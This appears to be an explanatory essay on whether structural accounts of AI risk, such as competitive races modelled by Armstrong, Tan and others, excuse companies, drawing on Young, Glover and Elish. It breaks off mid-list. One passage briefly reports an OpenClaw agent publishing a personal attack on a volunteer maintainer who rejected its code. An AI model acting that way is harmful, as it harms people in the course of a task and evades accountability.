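# Structural accounts of AI risk and the accountability of companies and governments

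## The structural account of AI risk and the charge that it excuses companies

A structural account of AI risk explains a harm by the incentives and constraints that shape the decisions of many people and organisations, and gives less weight to any one actor's malice or mistake. Competition between AI developers is the standard example. A company that wants three more months to test a product releases it early because it expects a rival to release something similar, and the rival reasons the same way. People who study AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and norms that steer the technology, use such accounts to explain why careful and well-meaning people still make dangerous choices.

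Critics answer with the accountability objection, which is that companies decide to race, investors and governments decide to reward them, and attributing the cause to "the race" excuses them all. Defenders give the structural reply, which is that blaming one company, however much it deserves the blame, leaves in place the pressures that would lead the next company to do the same. Much of the dispute depends on two quite different uses of the word "structural" and on a claim about fault that is missing from the article that introduced the idea.

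### Structure alongside misuse and accident

That article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), appeared on Lawfare, a US website about law and national security. It began with the two categories analysts then used to sort the risks. Misuse meant that a person used AI to do harm, for instance by faking a video or arming a cheap drone. An accident meant that a system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both views look mainly at the last step in a causal chain, so the remedies focus on that step too, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on access to dangerous tools, and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

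Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system before the First World War as a historical example. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, so that states acting largely in self-defence slid into a general war. The trains worked and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example shows what a structural cause would look like but does not prove that the railways were one.

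In their account, structure works in two directions. In one direction, AI can change the incentives that decision-makers face. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, and better data processing might let one state track another's missiles and submarines well enough to threaten that ability. A government that fears losing its deterrent has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive, and the resulting war might involve no AI weapons. The less dramatic examples are markets that increasingly favour large firms, workers who become cheaper to replace with AI, and the gradual loss of privacy as personal data becomes easier to collect and sell.

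Incentives also change how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, which they trace partly to career and market pressure on the engineers. They also quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed. A company or government makes a competition defence when it says its rivals left it no acceptable alternative, and Work made one for the United States in advance.

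The misuse, accident and structural views of AI risk make different assumptions about what would have happened if one person had behaved better. On the misuse view, taking away the attacker's motive or access removes most of the danger. On the accident view, a more patient or more competent engineer would have prevented the harm. The structural view assumes that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same, because others face the same incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than to ask what set the snow moving. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, adds that many different people could start the avalanche, so preventing it by watching people would mean stopping every one of them.

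The accountability objection is based on a weakness in the avalanche comparison. Nobody piles up the snow, but people do write the pay schemes, launch schedules and procurement rules that make an AI market dangerous. The assumption is also an empirical one. It is most plausible where many interchangeable actors could each do the damage, and least plausible where two or three companies set the pace for everyone else.

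Still, Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not claim in their 2019 article that nobody is at fault. They write that the usual way to change structural pressure within a country is for legislatures, agencies and courts to write regulation and specify legal liability, and that the biggest obstacle is regulators' lack of resources and competence. They find the problem harder internationally, since no authority stands above states, and they list what collective norms would need, including the political means to punish those who break them. Since they recommend liability and punishment, their account can hardly be one in which nobody is accountable. The claim that changing one actor would leave the risk about the same is about causes, and it is compatible with every actor being at fault. If ten companies skip the same safety test, all ten may have been negligent, even if the public would have been nearly as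 exposed had one of them run it.

Later writers have made the stronger claim, sometimes in passing. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), does so in its overview diagram, which describes structural risks as harms where "no single agent is at fault". In its text, however, the plan, which Dafoe co-wrote, defines them much as the 2019 article did, as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The diagram's claim about fault does not follow from this definition, which is about what would have prevented the harm.

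Shah and colleagues then set structural risks outside the scope of their plan, because such risks often need new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. That is a reasonable limit for a technical paper, and they call for shared standards to prevent a race to the bottom. But the paper still gives critics a strong example, because a leading developer describes a class of harms as no one's fault and leaves others to address it.

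*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further by sorting risks according to who or what bears primary responsibility. It assigns responsibility for misuse to humans, for misalignment to AI systems, and for systemic risk to "emergent effects", threats that no single actor intended. Read literally, the scheme means that no company or government can be primarily responsible for a systemic risk, whatever the facts.

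*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk, so the same event can be partly an accident, partly misuse and partly the product of bad incentives. On that reading, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contributed to a given harm, but little sense to ask what share of AI risk "is structural". Incentives can contribute to a harm without reducing the fault of the people involved.

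### Which word lets developers off

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, posted in January 2023 on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, the AI researcher David Krueger criticized the older practice of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. Krueger (2023) held that most of the existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or something comparable, is structural in the way climate change is. The word "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the disaster. He argued that the word "accident" absolves those who research, develop and deploy the technology, because it makes their failure to take an obvious danger seriously sound like bad luck. He expected the risk to come from more ordinary behavior, with somewhat selfish people accepting a little risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

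His post thus both gives a structural account and blames developers. He says that they "should have known better", that some of them almost certainly did, and that good intentions are no excuse. The post is evidence against the view that structural explanation and blame exclude each other.

Rohin Shah, later first author of the DeepMind plan, replied in a comment on Krueger's post that the terms have the opposite connotations. When people talk about a product, he argued, the word "accident" makes them ask why the maker did not deal with the problem. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents, for example, and people blame Boeing for them. "Structural" sounded to him as if the problem lay in the structure and no particular person or organisation had done wrong.

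Krueger called this a good point and conceded that there was a rhetorical case against the word, but he kept it because he thought it often described reality better. He answered that if the structure is left out, people will conclude that AI developers simply need to be more careful, even though incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. He did not dispute Shah's point about tone. His structural objection was that readers would draw the wrong conclusion about the remedy.

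Other commenters disagreed about whether the word "accident" excuses those responsible. Olivier Coutu wrote that people in road safety are giving up the word, which to Coutu suggests that whoever caused the harm should not be blamed. Steven Byrnes replied that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear plant failure, had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Coutu would have preferred "incident" there. Another commenter, who thought the talk of accidents was already a way of dodging complicity, asked, if no one is culpable, "then who killed the world?" When someone proposed "recklessness" as a replacement, Rob Bensinger objected that machine learning researchers who do not feel reckless at work would decide the term was about other people.

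This is thin evidence. A handful of fluent English speakers relied on their own sense of the two words and disagreed, which shows that neither word has a fixed effect on blame but not which one lowers it more. The thread does bring out a difference between two complaints about structural accounts. One is that an account is false because somebody could have acted otherwise without too great a sacrifice. The other, which is the only one Shah made, is that a true account can still leave readers with the impression that nobody did wrong.

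### Two uses of "structural"

Work in the tradition of Zwetsloot and Dafoe uses "structure" to mean incentives that no one designed, such as those created by timetables, arms races, and markets in which careful actors fall behind. Other work uses the word for arrangements of power that someone built and profits from. Calling a harm structural in the first sense tends to spread responsibility so widely that each actor bears little of it, while in the second sense it accuses whoever built the arrangement and profits from it.

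Maeda and Buening (2026) illustrate the second use in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, a study of chatbots that behave like people. In what they call the "safety" narrative, the harm such a chatbot does to its users is a malfunction or a user's error, to be fixed with technical tuning and disclosures, whereas in the "accountability" narrative the harm is structural and requires outside oversight. The harm is structural, they argue, because it comes from the business model. Human-like features foster attachment, attachment keeps people in the conversation, and the company extracts more value from each exchange. The harm therefore results from using the chatbot as intended, and it increases with use. On this view, safety work can add to the harm, because a more pleasant, better-behaved personality strengthens the attachment.

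The same usage appears in Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*. They criticize the habit of blaming users, citing proposals for carbon labels to help individuals pick efficient AI products, the notice telling ChatGPT's users to check important information, and the reminder on Character.ai, a companion app, that the companion is not a real person. They call instead for "structural remedies" in the form of compensation, product recalls, design changes and new legislation. Almost all of these are demands on companies or governments.

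Maitra and colleagues also draw on research on climate debates, which found that stories about individual responsibility and stories about systems crowd each other out because public attention is limited. They use this finding to explain why shaming users protects companies. If the finding holds for AI, though, structural accounts in the first sense could also crowd out stories about a particular company by focusing attention on racing and incentives.

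The two uses came into conflict in 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. DAIR, an independent AI research institute, published a response titled *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic Parrots" is a well-known critique of large language models. The statement says the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations". In the excerpt printed in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, it also denies that the race to build ever larger systems is preordained and calls it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". The profit motive is as structural an incentive as any in the 2019 article, but the statement's point is that acting on it is still a decision.

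Real arrangements often fit both uses. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 papers on AI unaccountability and analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, and one pattern they found was commercial secrecy. Companies whose advantage depends on proprietary models have a reason to resist transparency, and the paper calls the resulting opacity "an actively maintained condition driven by market logic". On this account, companies maintain the opacity under market pressure. So when someone calls a harm structural, a reader can reasonably ask whether anyone set up the arrangement, whether anyone could change it, and who gains while it lasts.

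### Blame, liability, accountability

A company could be "excused" from several different things, including blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition, under which an agent is to blame for a harm when the agent's faulty action caused it. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists the legal grades of fault in descending order: intent, oblique intent (harm as a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance the actor should have known about) and accident (harm that nobody could have been expected to foresee). Saying that no actor intended a harm rules out only the first of these. A company could still have been reckless or negligent, as Krueger expects AI developers to be.

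Legal liability means that the law requires someone to answer for a harm, typically by paying for it. Liability does not always follow blame. Cooper and colleagues note that the accountable or liable party may not have directly caused the harm, and may instead be chosen for its ability to pay, its ability to explain what happened or its place in a hierarchy. A party can also be to blame without being liable, because the law does not yet recognise some of the harms people associate with AI, such as manipulation.

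The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a parliamentary committee or the press. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Much of the AI literature has adopted this definition. Building on it, Cooper and colleagues argue that any real arrangement has to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. A company that publishes a frank report on its own failure is therefore transparent but not accountable if nobody is in a position to act on it.

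The responsibility discussed so far is backward-looking. Forward-looking responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) explains, sets blame aside and concerns what an agent can be expected to do to remedy a harm and prevent it from happening again. The philosopher Iris Marion Young built a theory of structural injustice on a similar contrast. Forward-looking responsibility suits structural accounts well because it gives people duties even where nobody was at fault. It also explains part of the critics' unease, because a company may be more comfortable accepting a share of the work of preventing future harm than answering for its past decisions.

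The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people each contributed part of an outcome. Helen Nissenbaum described how it arises in software in 1996. No single person in a company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. Cooper and colleagues add that in machine learning, one group chooses the data, another trains the model, and a third monitors it in use, and the whole system may rest on a model that a different company trained without a specific use in mind.

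The problem of many hands is different from competitive pressure, though the two often occur together. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to tell who did what. Competition gives separate decision-makers a common reason to take risks, and it can affect a company even when everyone there knows who approved the release.

Writers disagree about how far accountability fails when many people contribute to a harm. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through the stages as a solvable technical challenge. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, doubts that an accountability gap exists even in fragmented companies, since the business that deploys a system typically controls its goals, guardrails and monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues are more pessimistic, and argue that some combinations of actors, systems and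 institutions make accountability unachievable for as long as the combination lasts. Their test case is an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system, which published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. For over a week nobody could identify the person operating it. The case is serious, but it concerns an anonymous individual using free software, and is a poor guide to a large AI company with a registered address and a board.

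### The objection as four claims

With these terms in hand, the accountability objection comes apart into four claims:

1. The actors had choices. Pressure narrowed the options of companies and governments but left them some they could have lived with.
2. Structural wording lowers blame. People who read that "safety was sacrificed to the race" blame the company less than people who read that the company cut its safety tests.
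3. Lower blame means weaker sanctions from courts, regulators, legislators or the public.
4. Companies use the wording for that purpose.

Critics often make all four claims together, but each needs its own kind of evidence. The first, that the actor had room for choice, is a factual claim about the options it had under pressure and what it would have given up by taking each. The "Stochastic Parrots" statement asserts that there is such room in the AI race as a whole, while a competition defence denies it for one actor at one moment. Neither assertion settles the question until someone examines the options.

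The second claim is about the psychology and language of agentless descriptions, which report a harm without saying who did what. Shah's remark about how "structural" sounds is a hypothesis of this kind, and experiments can test it.

On the third, Maitra and colleagues argue that how powerful actors frame the causes of a harm shapes which remedies get priority. That is plausible, but the objection requires a closer link between blame and sanction than exists, because a party can be held liable for reasons other than blame. Structural explanations also don't always come with lenient recommendations. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, concludes that the actors whom experts judge most responsible have structural reasons not to act on that responsibility. It also names regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency requirements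 as instruments that could make those actors bear costs they now pass to others.

The evidence so far is weakest for the fourth claim, about motive. Nguyen and colleagues address it under "discursive insulation", their category for narratives that shield responsible actors by presenting AI as inevitable, too complex to govern or beyond human control. They assigned 27 passages from the scholarly literature to that category but only 4 from their interviews. Profit taking priority over accountability came up about equally in both, with 23 passages from the literature and 20 from the interviews. The counts measure how well each theme is grounded in the material, not how common the practice is. Even so, the AI professionals interviewed spoke readily about commercial pressure and seldom about self-serving narratives. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that practitioners either fail to recognise such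 strategies or take them for granted. Scholars may also see more strategy than there is. Internal company documents would be better evidence than either group's impressions.

Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A company may have had good alternatives even if no reader is misled about it. Structural wording may lower blame even when the writer is an academic with nothing to gain, in which case the second claim is true and the fourth is false. If the first claim is false in some case because every alternative was ruinous, the company deserves less blame, and the wording is not at fault for reducing it. The structural reply is that sanctions against one actor will not be enough. This contradicts none of the four claims, and a critic can agree with it and still want the sanctions.

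When writing or judging an account of an AI harm, it is sensible to start with what competition explains and individual fault does not, since otherwise there is no structural account to object to. The next step is to decide who remains responsible among those who acted under the pressure or created it, and then to test any defence based on competition against the options the actor really had. Checking the wording comes after this, because nobody can tell whether a sentence leaves out a responsible actor without knowing who the responsible actors are. Worked cases then show how to apply these steps when the facts are messy. The choice of remedies comes last, when it is clear which incentives need changing and who has to answer for the harm.

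## Finding what competition explains that individual fault does not

Suppose a court finds that an AI company was reckless, and the board replaces the chief executive with someone more careful. On the structural account, the public may be almost as exposed to risk as before, because customers and investors move to faster rivals. The careful executive then either speeds up again or runs a company that matters less. Over time, the leading firms are those that were willing to cut corners, so competition also affects who makes the decisions.

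Individual fault can explain why one company skipped a test, but it poorly explains why several companies, run by people with different views, skip similar tests in the same year, or why people who fear a technology keep building it. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the post days after OpenAI had released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. One explanation is hypocrisy. Formal models of races offer another, whose assumptions a reader can check.

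### A race in which every team skimps

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents an early and very simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. Differences in capability mostly decide the race when μ is large, but a team can win by cutting precautions when μ is small.

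Only the winner's safety level, s, affects the outcome. With probability s the winner's AI works, and the winner gets 1 while each losing team gets 1 − e. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster and everyone gets 0. Here e is "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing to one another. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε:

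- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

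With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. The teams in both races have the same goals and range of skill, so the extra 30 percentage points come entirely from the number of competitors. An investigator who studied the character of any one team would not find the cause.

Better information can increase the risk, which rises from 50% to 67% if each of the two teams knows its own capability or if both know everything. A team that knows it is weak makes up for it by cutting precautions, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has less room to be careful. More teams generally mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot. In that case only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

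These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has no regulators, no courts and no customers who value safety. Precautions always slow a team down, and a team that causes the disaster loses no more than the other teams. Enmity is also an attitude of the teams, which they could change. If e falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk falls from 80% to 60% with five teams and from 50% to zero with two. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. So even in this model, the danger comes partly from the setting and partly from what the competitors want. Every team was also free to choose a higher s and accept a worse chance of winning. Whether it ought to have done so is a moral question outside the model.

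### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

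As in the older model, more competitors mean more danger. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The new result is a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative for a firm, yet firms still race. Wioletta Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

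Competition explains why executives might sincerely warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm lets each one spend more on safety without falling behind. The explanation does not show that any particular executive is sincere, because an insincere one would behave the same way.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone. Tan's own model concerns the timing of deployment, but simple arithmetic shows the mechanism. Let W be the value of winning, D the cost of a disaster to each side, and p the chance that whoever deploys first causes one. If the rival will deploy anyway, a firm that waits can expect −pD, while a firm that deploys first can expect (1 − p)W − pD. The difference is (1 − p)W, which does not depend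 on D. Doubling D makes both options worse by the same amount, so it does not change the choice. Tan calls the conditions under which firms deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the potential disaster grows.

The argument depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Suppose instead that the rival would hold back if the firm did. Holding back is then worth 0 and deploying alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, so the risk of disaster affects the firm's choice again. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, works through this case. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, deploying alone is worth less than holding back once p exceeds 10%.

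In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Above that 10% threshold, the race is instead a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and prefers to race if it doesn't. Mutual restraint is then stable if each side can verify what the other is doing. Tan reports a similar result from a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, but argues that the model describes the period before a race begins. Once the race is under way, in Tan's view, a firm has to assume its rival is accelerating.

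That is a factual disagreement about what a given rival would do at a given time, and the answer may depend on what the firm itself does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Both count against the strongest version of the structural reply, in which nothing one company does can change the level of risk.

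Competition can even make firms too slow to release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose between releasing a product now and testing it first. A large first-mover advantage can push both to release too early. But if the two products are very similar and tests before release are unreliable, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from the other's release. Sometimes neither releases, even where their joint profit would be highest if both did.

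All of these are models of how rational actors would behave under stated conditions. They show that competition can lead people who are not reckless to take reckless risks, so a bad outcome need not be the work of bad people. They cannot show that this happened in a particular company. Attributing a real decision to "the race" requires evidence that being first carried a large reward, that the skipped precaution would have caused a delay, and that rivals would have gone ahead.

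### Five firms and the "no difference" argument

People often confuse the claim that one firm's restraint would not be enough with the claim that it would make no difference. In an example that shows the distinction, five firms are building a dangerous system, and each has an independent 40% chance of causing the same disaster. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the total risk is about 92%.

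| Firms still building | Risk of disaster | Reduction from the latest withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | |
| 4 | 87% | 5 points |
| 3 | 78% | 9 points |
| 2 | 64% | 14 points |
| 1 | 40% | 24 points |
| 0 | 0% | 40 points |

The structural reply rests on the first two rows. Removing one firm completely, by shame, bankruptcy or court order, still leaves an 87% chance of disaster. If one firm halves its risk to 20%, the total falls only to 90%, but if shared rules make all five do so, it falls to 67%. An explanation of why the public is in such danger therefore has to mention that five firms are building the system, a fact that no description of one firm's conduct contains.

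The firm that stays in may still argue that its own decision makes no difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003) examines this argument in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of an essay he published in English in 1975. He describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly says that someone else will do the work otherwise. Glover notes that the same argument would excuse a hired killer or a guard at a Nazi gas chamber, since someone can always be found to do those jobs too. He also thinks the argument is hard to answer for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. Kagan (2011) treats such cases as a general problem for consequentialist views.

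Glover distinguishes the claim that an act makes little difference from the claim that it makes none. The first often rests on an illusion of scale. A donation that saves one person from famine looks trivial beside the whole famine, but it is not trivial to that person. Similarly, a cut of five points looks small only beside 92, and if the disaster would kill a million people, that cut means about 52,000 fewer expected deaths.

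Glover gives another example for contributions that really are too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers lose their lunches again, though no bandit has done any of them noticeable harm. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the total harm, which he calls the principle of divisibility. The principle would apply to an AI market with hundreds of small developers, each adding an imperceptible amount of risk.

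"Someone else will do it" is a different claim, and as a defence it is only as good as the evidence that a replacement is available. If a sixth firm with the same 40% risk takes the place of the one that withdraws, the total returns to 92%, cancelling the five-point reduction. If the newcomer is less careful and has a 60% risk, the withdrawal raises the total to about 95%. If there is only a one in two chance that a firm with the same 40% risk steps in, the expected reduction is between two and three points. Evidence of a replacement may be easy to find for a laboratory job with many qualified applicants, but it is harder to find for a company with billions of dollars of computing equipment and a staff that few rivals could match.

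Glover argues that the scientist's decision has side effects even if someone else would certainly take their place. A scientist who refuses could do more useful research, might influence colleagues, and can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves spirals. For example, a party that loses votes looks like a lost cause and then loses more. Withdrawals from a race could work in the same way, which would matter because each withdrawal in the table reduces the risk by more than the one before. If the first firm's exit persuades a second to leave, together they cut the risk by 14 points. A firm that pauses, as some AI companies did in 2026, may therefore affect the risk mainly by influencing what its rivals do next.

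Glover doesn't claim that side effects always settle the matter. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospect of work might be justified in taking the job. Others would reject the whole calculation and refuse on principle, as Solzhenitsyn did when he said that the lie might come into the world but not through him. Glover replies that others may suffer for such a refusal, and that people can admire someone's character without thinking the decision right.

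The example also assumes that the firms' failures are independent. If all five systems shared one hidden flaw, they would fail together or not at all, and the risk would be 40% whether there were five firms or one. A firm's withdrawal would then not reduce the risk unless every other firm had already left. Reality is probably somewhere in between because, as Choi and colleagues point out, many AI products derive from a few underlying models and may inherit the same defects. The example also doesn't establish each firm's share of responsibility for the disaster. Even if failures are independent, the same firm's exit reduces the risk by 5 percentage points if it leaves first and by 40 if it leaves last. This is one reason why joint responsibility for a jointly caused harm needs a separate argument.

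### When an account names only the culprit

People who explain a failure only by naming a culprit often name the wrong person, or too few people. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the nearest human operator is held morally and legally responsible for the failure of a system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system.

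One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators were judging it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Workers had also been told to test valves in a way that cut corners and saved money.

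Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that Steven Byrnes cited in the LessWrong thread found systemic problems, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Byrnes was right that there was plenty of blame, but much of it fell on people who had been working with misleading instruments.

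Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects that the explanation stopped with them. The designers of the control room, the managers and the regulators also made decisions open to question. In this case, a more structural account gives a critic more people to hold responsible.

Users of AI products can end up in a similar position. Maitra and colleagues point out that people are scolded for wasting energy by being polite to chatbots, although the same chatbots suggest follow-up questions that keep the conversation going. They cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, and note that the products deliver such errors in a confident and persuasive tone. They accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers who filed false information generated by AI, since lawyers have a professional duty to check it. But penalising one lawyer does not change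 the design of the product for the next user.

A dismissed chief executive's successor likewise inherits the same investors, rivals and launch dates. In an example from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the Uber engineers who switched off their test car's emergency brake felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects. The change of chief executive had not relieved the pressure on them. One case is weak evidence about successors in general, though, and a dismissal can change incentives if the next executive expects the same treatment. The reply is most convincing when punishment is rare, or when it falls on a scapegoat and everyone in the industry knows it.

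The record in other industries suggests that companies have often preferred explanations that blame individuals, although critics of structural accounts tend to assume that companies welcome them. In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein distinguish explanations that locate a problem in individual behaviour (the i-frame) from those that locate it in rules and institutions (the s-frame). They had long worked in the i-frame themselves and had come to think this was a mistake. One of their reasons is that corporate opponents of regulation and taxation have long promoted individual explanations, because these draw attention and support away from systemic reform. Their main examples are climate change, obesity, retirement savings and plastic waste. A packaging company, for instance, has less to fear from legislators if the public blames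 litter on the people who drop it.

This is good evidence that structural accounts do not always favour companies, though it does not show that they never do. The individuals in Chater and Loewenstein's examples are mostly consumers, but an AI company can shift attention from itself to either its customers or its competitors. It can say that users should check the answers, or that the race forced it to act as it did. A company that blames the race, unlike one that blames its users, has described a problem that common rules could solve, so its critics can ask whether it supports such rules.

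## Deciding who remains responsible when a structure causes harm

When competition explains why a whole industry skimps on safety, that explanation leaves open who has to answer for the harm and who has to change the conditions behind it. The philosopher Iris Marion Young worked on this problem until her death in 2006. Much of the later debate starts from Sandy, a character in her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011).

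In an example from Iris Marion Young, Sandy is a single mother of two who works in a shopping mall. Her landlord sells the building, and she has to find a flat she can afford within reach of her job and her children's school. Rents are rising but wages are not, cheap flats are far from the jobs, and commuting and childcare are expensive. The landlord, the developer and the employers all act lawfully and without malice, yet Sandy ends up on the brink of homelessness. Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, note that Young acknowledged that Sandy's own choices were relevant to her troubles, since she could have trained for better work before having children. But Young was concerned with whether anyone should be in such a vulnerable position.

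Young called Sandy's situation a structural injustice. She said this kind of injustice exists when social processes systematically threaten large groups of people with domination, or with losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others power or wide opportunities.

### Young's two models of responsibility

Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. An investigator traces a harm to an agent, checks that the agent acted voluntarily and with enough knowledge, and then assigns blame, punishment or a duty to compensate. Young also includes strict liability, under which owners may have to pay for damage done by their property even if they were not at fault. She objects that nobody can trace Sandy's predicament to a particular agent in this way.

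Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, used the clothing trade to develop her alternative, the social connection model. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from an importer, which ordered them from a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many small factories and people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The workers' wages were often less than 6% of the retail price.

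The factory owners in such a chain defend themselves by saying that they operate on the edge of solvency, that rivals constantly try to undercut them, and that they cannot afford better wages or ventilation. Young found this plausible as a description of their position, but she still thought that owners who break labour law should be punished and that states that fail to enforce it should be blamed. She allowed that some poor countries are under severe pressure to attract investment, but she saw no excuse for the United States.

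She also made a version of the structural reply, which is that for every factory that closes, two more are likely to open somewhere else. She therefore wanted a second kind of responsibility alongside liability. It differs from liability in five ways:

| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Those who caused the harm, which tends to clear everyone else | All who contribute to the unjust process by their actions |
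| Ordinary practice | The acceptable baseline, from which a wrong departs | Possibly part of the injustice |
| Direction in time | Mainly towards the past | Mainly towards the future |
| Sharing | Attaches to particular agents | Each person bears it together with others |
| What it requires | Punishment or compensation | Collective action to change the process |

Anyone who cites Young to show that nobody is to blame for an industry's conduct leaves out half of her view. She wrote that convicting the thugs who beat factory workers does not absolve the multinational companies, and she never suggested excusing the thugs because the companies are also responsible.

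If everyone in the process is responsible, the next question is how much each has to do. Young gave four grounds for deciding, which Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, sets out:

- Power is the capacity to influence the process that produces the harm.
- Privilege is the benefit an agent gets from that process.
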